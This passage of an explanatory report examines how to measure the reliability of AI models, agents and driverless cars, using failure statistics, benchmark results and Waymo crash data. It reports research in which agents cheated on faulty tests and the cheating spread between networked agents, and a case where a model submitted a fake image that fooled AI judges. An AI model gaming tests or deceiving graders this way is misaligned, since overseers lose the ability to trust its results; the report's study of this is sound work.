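A weaker assumption is that updated versions are usually better than old ones. Under this assumption, more failure-free use of the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because the better the old version proves to be, the more likely it is that the new one is worse. In one example from the 2022 paper, this began after about 500 million uses without a failure.

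An assessor can be certain that a new software version is better than the old one and still overestimate its reliability. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that using the old version's range of likely failure rates as the starting belief about the new one can make predictions too optimistic.

Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 10% of uses. An update leaves a perfect version unchanged and reduces a 10% failure rate to 0.1%. The new version then runs 100 times without failing. An assessor who still considers only 0% and 10% possible will be almost sure that the new version is perfect, since a 10% failure rate would almost certainly have produced a failure by then. But a version that fails 0.1% of the time would pass this test nine times in ten. The assessor expects about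 one failure in 380,000 uses, while the correct estimate is about one in 2,100.

An AI provider could base φ on its own update history. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this rule, a provider would need 18 harmless updates in a row to be 95% confident that the next one will be harmless. Someone must also have checked that those updates were harmless, which Anthropic's tests initially failed to do for the new prompt line.

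The credit from earlier operation may be small in practice. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a numerical example of a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. Only the season changes in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

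### Why frequent updates may be less of a problem

A popular AI service can rebuild its record quickly. At 100 million conversations a day, it collects 300,000 in about four minutes, although checking them takes longer. A few days of use also lack variety, however many conversations they include. Aviation's 12-month window covers every season, but a weekend of chatbot use might include few office tasks and no examination period.

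A provider can also try an update on a small group first. Suppose it gives a new version to 1% of users, who together have a million conversations a day, and the version has a severe fault that appears on average once in a million conversations. Over three days, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and would appear three times on average. With a full release, it would appear about 300 times in the same period. The trial helps only if someone recognises the fault when it appears.

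AI laboratories use similar reasoning to defend iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them. OpenAI argues that its tests can't predict every problem and that real use helps it find subtle ones. The company also learned from the sycophancy episode how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not made a primary focus. The argument for iterative deployment is good when failures are mild and the provider can reverse them. It is much weaker when the first failure might do serious harm, because users would be hurt before the provider could learn from it.

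*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal counterpart to this argument for driverless cars, a method called confidence bootstrapping. It ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. Early stages limit the risk, and safe operation then justifies a stronger prediction. For AI, the provider would still have to decide how much of that evidence still applies after an update.

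Software failures are also easier to reuse as tests than engine failures. An AI provider can give a new version the same prompt that the old one failed on, whereas an engine maker can't repeat a flight exactly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and introduce riskier changes gradually. Its newer models may also help catch faults. When Anthropic supplied all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug that had made Claude Code forgetful, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it.

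Replaying old failures mainly protects against known problems. The tests also become less informative if developers train a model until it passes them, because the model may still fail on a slightly different prompt.

Finally, a provider can freeze a version so that customers keep using it while its record grows. This would remove much of the statistical problem but delay improvements. Zhang and Esposito warn, though, that the supplier can change the system it runs under the same version name. The reliability of the interviewing agent they studied changed even between its recorded updates.

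### When copies fail together

Running more copies of a model provides less evidence than it seems to, because the copies share faults. Two engines of one type may also share a design fault, but they wear separately and may have parts from different batches. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Many failures on the same day may therefore have a single cause.

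This also limits how much one copy can protect against another's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong and a second copy checks its answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 question in 10,000. But suppose each copy fails on 40% of the hardest 2% of questions and on 0.2% of the rest. Each is still wrong about 1% of the time, but both are now wrong on about 32 questions in 10,000.

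Using a different model may help less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs to do the same job. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail on the same input.

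Agents can also influence one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, but an agent could instead report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

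Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It was 12% by then where they posted warnings.

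In a network of 191 agents besides the planted ones, 30% is about 57 cheaters. Counting them as 57 independent failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence, since many of them probably trace back to one planted agent. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so a log of updates could not be used to explain why cheating became more common.

The network figures alone don't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, but other experiments in the study support that explanation. Showing Luna one cheat that the system had accepted raised its cheating rate from 44% to 96%. That 44% was already much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. In a separate comparison, Vaid traced a similar difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

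It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating carried over to new problems in one experiment, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

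## What measurements of language models and agents show

Researchers have measured AI failures on elementary questions, simulated customer service, real freelance projects and, in one case, a single agent's work for a company. The measurements closest to real use are the most informative about failures in service, but the hardest to repeat under the same conditions.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

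*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that answers one variant correctly also answers the others correctly, and does so every time.

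The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family of questions, their average dropped to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet all five got at least one correct answer in every family, so they were able to answer these questions but didn't do so reliably.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model has more chances to make a mistake over a longer series of answers. Suppose a model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family, one on each of four tries at each of four variants. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass 61% of families if its errors were independent, and about 97% if they all fell in the same few families. If families are scored this way, an average of 86% means that the errors partly cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of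 wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

These scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets an easy question wrong in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues started with AI blunders shared on social media, wrote new questions, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but using the scores to estimate an everyday error rate would be like estimating a shutdown rate from engines with a known fault.

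### Agents on simulated tasks

An agent has more ways to be inconsistent than a chatbot, since it can take different steps or spend different amounts of money on the same job. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 checked airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which a general assistant has to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. They ran each model on every task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, and ran the tasks again with a 20% chance of injecting faults such as tool errors.

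Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in structured customer service than in open-ended tasks, where there are more ways to fail.

Some aspects of reliability clearly improved. Newer models broke the airline's rules much less often, and most of the remaining violations were mild. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Newer models' stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rates. That alone doesn't help a user decide which results to check, because an agent can report 70% confidence on every task and succeed on 70% of them. On GAIA, the newest models were little better than older ones at reporting higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong, and some were worse.

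Agents remained inconsistent, often failing when they repeated a task they could solve. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

The study has several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and an AI judge decided which actions broke the rules. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are with ordinary settings.

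Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ran on their default settings because providers don't offer control over their randomness. Any extra randomness could hide some improvement in the newer models' consistency. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, since reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning.

### Why success can rise while consistency falls

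A task that an agent never completes counts as perfectly consistent. As agents improve, many tasks go from impossible to possible but unreliable, and only later become routine. Partway through, the success rate rises while the consistency score falls. The table shows this for three imaginary agents, scored with the Princeton group's formula for outcome consistency over a large number of runs.

| Agent | Always completes | Completes half the time | Never completes | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
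|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% of tasks | None | 80% of tasks | 20% | 1.0 |
| Middle | 40% of tasks | 60% of tasks | None | 70% | 0.4 |
| Late | 90% of tasks | 10% of tasks | None | 95% | 0.9 |

The middle agent fails much less often than the early one, so a count of failures would correctly show progress, even though the middle agent's failures are harder to predict.

Whether an agent's inconsistency matters depends on how easily someone can check its results. If the user can recognise a correct answer, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in four independent tries 94% of the time. If nobody can check, the extra tries only produce conflicting answers. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents that help a person and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might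 be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

A low consistency score must eventually rise if the success rate keeps rising. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time must score at least 0.88, however its failures are distributed. Weak consistency is therefore compatible with fast progress, and may partly be a sign that agents are attempting tasks they have only recently become able to do.

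### Everyday chores and paid projects

Other tests more closely resemble the work people delegate. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a set of 100 chores modelled on more than 10 million real interactions with agents. An agent might have to reconcile expenses or book a venue using a messy collection of emails, receipts and outdated records. Across 53,100 runs with 12 models, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of tasks.

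The agent failed at least one safety check in 15.7% of all attempts. That figure combines good and bad models, and some tasks contained planted malicious instructions, so it doesn't show how often the best agents break rules in ordinary work.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects from the freelance market. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, and in total they took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. In one project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

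The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results up to July 2026. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date of result | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects below professional standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 97.5% |
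| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each | About 79% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% | 58.7% |

The best success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, while the failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. If an agent fails at nearly everything at first, its success rate can multiply many times before its failure rate halves. The engine record counts failures, so the 40% fall is the fairer comparison. The change was still remarkably fast, and if it continues for another year, the failure rate could fall much further.

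The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed the agents' work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the agents had up to 24 hours per project and access to over 30 professional programs. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. A measurement of deployed AI systems should include such changes, but they make it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the models.

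US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest in July. 新智元 also reports that a task's length and its difficulty for AI, which are linked in fields such as programming, were not linked across the index's projects.

The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the research group Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. A few weeks later, in the follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An agent can meet about two-thirds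 of a rubric's requirements and still not do the job well enough to replace a person.

### One agent followed for five months

All of these tests compare different models on chosen tasks. Zhang and Esposito's study of micro1's interviewing agent, Zara, is closer to an engine's service record because it follows one system through months of real work. Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week between March and September 2026. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings from late March to late August, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

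One checklist for evaluating an agent had nine categories, including interruptions, delays and sound quality. The average of the nine scores is an index of how well the agent worked. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as dropped sessions, which are the nearest equivalent to engine shutdowns.

The index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August, or about half the typical spread between the scores of individual recordings. Conversation structure improved most clearly. Reviewers found at least one structural problem in 63% of interviews at the start and 23% at the end. Delays also became less common, though this is less certain after allowing for the number of categories tested. Interruption handling and three other categories showed no clear change.

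Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Someone comparing only March and August would see little change, while someone starting from May would see a 60% fall.

The rise came after a large update on April 12. From the two batches before the update to the two after it, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations, but the critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The update may have fixed common problems while adding a serious one. Some of the failures may also never have happened during the interviews. Out-of-sync audio and video accounted for 73% of critical failures, and a fault in the recording system could have made some interviews that had run properly look broken.

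The figures also give a rough idea of how many failures lead to a complaint. If the reviewed interviews were typical, there were at least 800 critical failures a week, based on the lowest weekly volume and the lowest August rate. Candidates filed about 320 interview-related support tickets a week, so at most about 40% of critical failures led to a ticket, and probably far fewer did. The share would be higher if some of the failures appeared only in the recordings and not in the live interviews.

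### Telling a better agent from a stricter reviewer

Zhang and Esposito would have found no improvement in the index if they had not corrected for differences between reviewers. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of each batch after that. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's, a larger difference than the agent's total improvement over five months.

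The correction treats each score as a sum:

Score = condition of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + chance

Suppose reviewer A gives the first batch of recordings an average of 80 points. A and B then each score half of the second batch, and A's scores average 85 while B's average 77. The raw average is 81, so the agent appears to have improved by one point. But A and B scored similar recordings of the same agent from the same fortnight, so the eight-point gap between them must come from the reviewers. Adding eight points to B's scores puts them on A's scale and raises the second batch's average to 85, which means the agent improved by five points.

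In the actual data, the index rose by a negligible 0.002 standard deviations a month without the correction and by 0.102 with it. The index rose by 0.124 when calculated from A's scores alone, which is good evidence that the correction didn't create the trend.

The correction for B has to be separate for each category, because B was much stricter than A about delays, only slightly stricter about the structure of the conversation, and more lenient about critical failures. Judging whether a pause is too long leaves more room for disagreement than noticing that the video has frozen.

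It also assumes that neither reviewer received harder interviews than the other within a batch and that each stayed equally strict throughout. These assumptions hold only approximately, and the gap between reviewers A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. If both had gradually become more lenient, scores would have risen even if the agent had stayed the same, and comparing the two reviewers couldn't have revealed this.

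A reviewer's severity affects whether an interview is judged to have gone well, much as a crew's caution affects the engine shutdown rate, though no one has to judge whether an engine stopped. Zhang and Esposito point out that AI judges also differ in severity, so switching versions of a judge is like changing reviewers.

### How long an evaluation stays useful

The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous recorded release, in April. That release may have taken time to show its full effect. Someone may also have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have altered the underlying model, or the agent may have started interviewing a different mix of candidates.

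Zhang and Esposito used unexplained movements like this one to estimate how quickly a review goes out of date:

Uncertainty after h weeks = √(P + q × h)

P is the uncertainty just after the last review, expressed as a variance, and q is the variance that unexplained changes add each week. The weekly changes had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is about 0.0074, and P is small by comparison. After about five weeks, the uncertainty reaches 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the change around the April update, so the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened since its last review.

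The five-week figure is very rough, with a 95% range of one to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came from the single jump in late May, and the remaining data are consistent with no drift. The formula assumes steady drift, but a company in this position may instead see months of stability and then a sudden change.

Even so, the estimate suggests that the 12-month window regulators use for engines would be too long for an agent like this. If the drift continued at the same rate for a year, the uncertainty would reach about 0.62 standard deviations, more than the improvement from March to August. A year-old review would then be nearly useless for describing the current agent.

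### Why the study doesn't show what caused the improvement

Support tickets moved in the same direction as the reviews. Interview-related tickets grew by 3.7% a month, an increase that could be chance, while tickets about technical problems, which the same people file through the same system, grew by roughly 15% a month. Interview-related tickets therefore fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones.

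The ratio would also have fallen if technical problems had become more common for reasons unrelated to the interviewer, so the fall in tickets per interview is useful evidence too. Both measures still depend on how readily candidates complain.

Some of the improvement may also have come from changes in the candidates rather than in the agent. Between March and May, the share of interviews that were for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%. From June, more candidates arrived through searches and advertisements and fewer through referrals. If the later candidates had better internet connections, for example, their interviews would have gone more smoothly even with the same agent. The categories that improved mostly match the parts of the system that engineers had worked on, which makes a change in candidates a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

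The study does not establish whether the reviews caused the improvement, because the company reviewed the agent throughout and there is no similar period or group without reviews for comparison. Engineers might have found and fixed the same problems anyway. No entry in the change log cites a reviewer's finding, and code changes did not cluster in the week after reviewers completed their work. This isn't strong evidence that the reviews had no effect. In a simulation where every change followed a finding with a delay of up to three weeks, the test for clustering detected the connection only 37% of the time.

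Zhang and Esposito suggest recording which finding led to each change and deliberately reviewing more in some periods than in others. Reviewing only some groups of users wouldn't work, because they all share the same agent, so a repair reaches everyone at once.

### Failure rates from laboratories' traffic

AI laboratories handle far more conversations than micro1 does interviews, so they could measure much rarer failures. But a figure from real traffic is not necessarily comparable to a shutdown rate. For example, Anthropic's 16% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is the share of requests affected in the worst hour of one incident, and some of those requests may still have received good answers.

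Failure rates measured in production would show progress across releases only if each release used the same definition of failure and the same denominator. Suppose a laboratory reports that its old model failed in 2% of conversations and its new one in 1.5% of responses. If each conversation contains four responses and failures are independent, the new model fails in 5.9% of conversations, so it is less reliable than the old one even though its reported rate is lower.

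Keeping the same AI judge would not be enough to make the rates comparable. 新智元 reports that AI judges the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

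The safest remedy is to have people check a random sample from every release, with at least one reviewer working on both the old release and the new. The cost depends mainly on how rare the failures are. Micro1 paid its reviewers about $7,800 a month to measure critical failures that occurred in at least 2.5% of interviews. If the failures had occurred in one in 1,000 interviews, the reviewers would have had to watch 25 times as many recordings to find the same number, at a cost of about $195,000 a month.

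## The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the deployed AI systems that most resemble an engine fleet. A crash is a physical event, the operator logs every mile, and American law requires companies to report crashes. The operators also keep updating the software, so these cars show what a failure record can look like for an AI product that changes while in use. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its public taxi service in Phoenix in 2020.

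### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The order covers crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). A company therefore can't keep a crash off the record by handing control to a person at the last moment.

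The early versions of the order covered deaths, trips to hospital, towed vehicles, airbag deployments, crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, and almost any other physical contact. Teoh and colleagues found 977 separate incidents in the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged that 76 of them weren't crashes. In some of those, the car had run over small debris. Many of the real crashes are very mild. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has analysed, which exclude those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

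An amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, effective June 16, 2025, moved the reporting threshold closer to that for human drivers, who in many states must report damage to the police only when it exceeds roughly $1,000. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the order's basic structure is unchanged but some of the duties are significantly lighter.

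The change in reporting rules makes it harder to tell whether driverless cars are improving. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Some of that fall must come from minor crashes that companies no longer had to report. The mileage is also uncertain, because the industry-wide estimate averages two very different figures for Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments are a better basis for a trend, since companies have had to report them throughout.

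The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so nobody outside those companies can calculate a reliable crash rate for them.

### Waymo's rates and the human benchmark

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

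| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% (92–98%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The ranges are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

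To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate for those crashes by nearly half. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

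The Waymo and human rates both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make Waymo look about 1.7 times as bad as it should, much like comparing a shutdown rate per aircraft-hour with one per engine-hour.

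Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a review and analysis of driverless crashes, describes a 2025 paper that covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

In an independent check using a different method, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of the crashes in that 22% involved driverless Waymos, which had travelled about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only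 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from 60% to 76%, even if every judgement about what people would report was right.

The two methods give different results for San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found a reduction of 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The studies count different crashes, but the benchmark probably explains much of the gap. IIHS used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its taxis use, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. The finding that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

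Newer vehicles don't seem to explain the difference. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 86% fewer than recent human-driven models. But the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and human drivers crash more often late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in Waymo's data drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, so the rates are little evidence of how the cars would do on freeways or in snow.

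### Whether the rate has fallen

The engine record is impressive because the shutdown rate fell. Waymo's record mainly shows a rate that has stayed well below the human one.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a team at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. The rate up to June 2026 is higher, at 0.67, but this isn't good evidence that the cars got worse. The earlier figure is based on about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2. Waymo was also driving in fewer places then.

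More recent figures suggest a slight decline. Waymo reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for the 220.6 million miles its cars had driven by the end of March 2026. Subtracting those totals from the June totals leaves 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles between April and June, or 0.53 per million. If the true rate had stayed constant, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

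The human benchmark fell too, from 3.91 per million miles up to March to about 3.2 for April to June. As a result, Waymo's injury rate went only from 82% below the human rate before April to 83% below it afterwards. The benchmark may have fallen because Waymo drove more in places where people crash less often, or because it updated the data behind the benchmark.

Total crash counts are a worse guide, because they rise as the fleet grows. KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes there rose as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. A wider analysis, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), found no significant trend in incidents per million miles, but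 it divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

Waymo's rate may also be approaching a floor that better software can't easily lower, because a car that brakes more smoothly can still be hit from behind by an inattentive driver. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other cars ran into them from behind only 40% less often.

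A better test would compare software versions. Waymo combines all its releases in one total, which avoids the question of whether an update resets the count. It argues that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, which was a good reason at 7 million miles. Now a single quarter is enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo had 27 injury crashes between April and June, where human drivers would have had about 161. Comparing one release with the next would take more data, because there are fewer crashes to count and the differences are probably smaller.

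The crash reports already identify the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) sorted 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 by software version, of which there were three, but had to estimate each version's mileage from the company's announcements. If Waymo published miles by version, outsiders could calculate a crash rate for each.

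### How many miles it takes to show that fewer people die

Death rates are much harder to measure than injury rates. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than the benchmark. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

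At the end of June 2026, Waymo was 3.7 million miles short of 275 million. It was driving nearly 4 million miles a week, so it probably reached that distance in early July. But 275 million miles count as proof only if nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for taxis on city streets, because it includes deaths on freeways and motorcycles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately, and it groups them with serious injuries.

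Stronger claims take far more driving to support. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars are 20% less deadly than human drivers. A larger improvement could be detected in far fewer miles. If the cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile, about 580 million miles would give a more than 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Waymo would reach that total in about 18 months at its recent pace.

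Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's record doesn't contradict this, because the company drove most of its miles while running a taxi service. One objection is that their calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it drives. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that earlier evidence. Counting the earlier evidence can reduce the miles required, but only to the extent that it is trustworthy.

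### Recalls and disengagements

A company that finds a safety defect in its driverless cars can recall the software and send a corrected version to the whole fleet. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, agreed to a software recall in May 2025 after one of its cars crashed in Las Vegas. A software recall resembles an airworthiness directive but doesn't require fitting a part to each vehicle.

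It is difficult to show that such a repair has worked. If a fault caused one crash in a million miles, the corrected cars would have to drive about three million miles without a repeat before engineers could be reasonably confident that they had made the fault rarer. Between 2021 and 2024, Zoox had only 10 crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought might have been reported to the police. With so few crashes and no full mileage record, a year without a repeat after the recall would be weak evidence that the fault had gone. Someone would also have to read the later crash reports to check whether any of the crashes had the same cause.

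Individual crashes have sometimes mattered more than crash rates. Uber's self-driving programme shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The programme at Cruise, a General Motors company, also shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. ETOPS regulators, by contrast, generally treat a single engine shutdown as a reason to investigate.

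Before the cars drove alone, people often judged them by disengagements, which are times when the automation gave up control or a safety driver took over. Google published a report on its cars' disengagements in 2015. Companies defined the term differently, and the measure fell out of favour. One company might count every takeover, and another only those it thought had prevented a crash. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analysed a takeover afterwards to judge what the car would have done without it, so the company partly decided what counted as a failure.

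The count also depended on the driver and the route. A cautious safety driver produced more disengagements with the same car, and a company could improve its figures by testing on empty suburban roads. Trying to lower the count could be dangerous if it discouraged drivers from intervening. A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to take over, so the measure loses its original meaning once the car enters service. Counting how often people interrupt an AI agent would have similar problems.

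### What language models could borrow

Providers of language models could copy the most useful parts of this system. They already log conversations and tasks, so they could publish exposure figures as Waymo does. A regulator could require them to report certain failures, preferably with a reporting threshold that stays the same for years. The regulator would also need a way to process the reports, since Teoh and colleagues warn that reading each crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

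An outside benchmark would be harder to build for other kinds of AI. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because states have long collected crash records and mileage. Few employers keep comparable records of how often their staff write faulty code or give customers wrong information, so researchers would have to measure human error rates on the same work the AI does.

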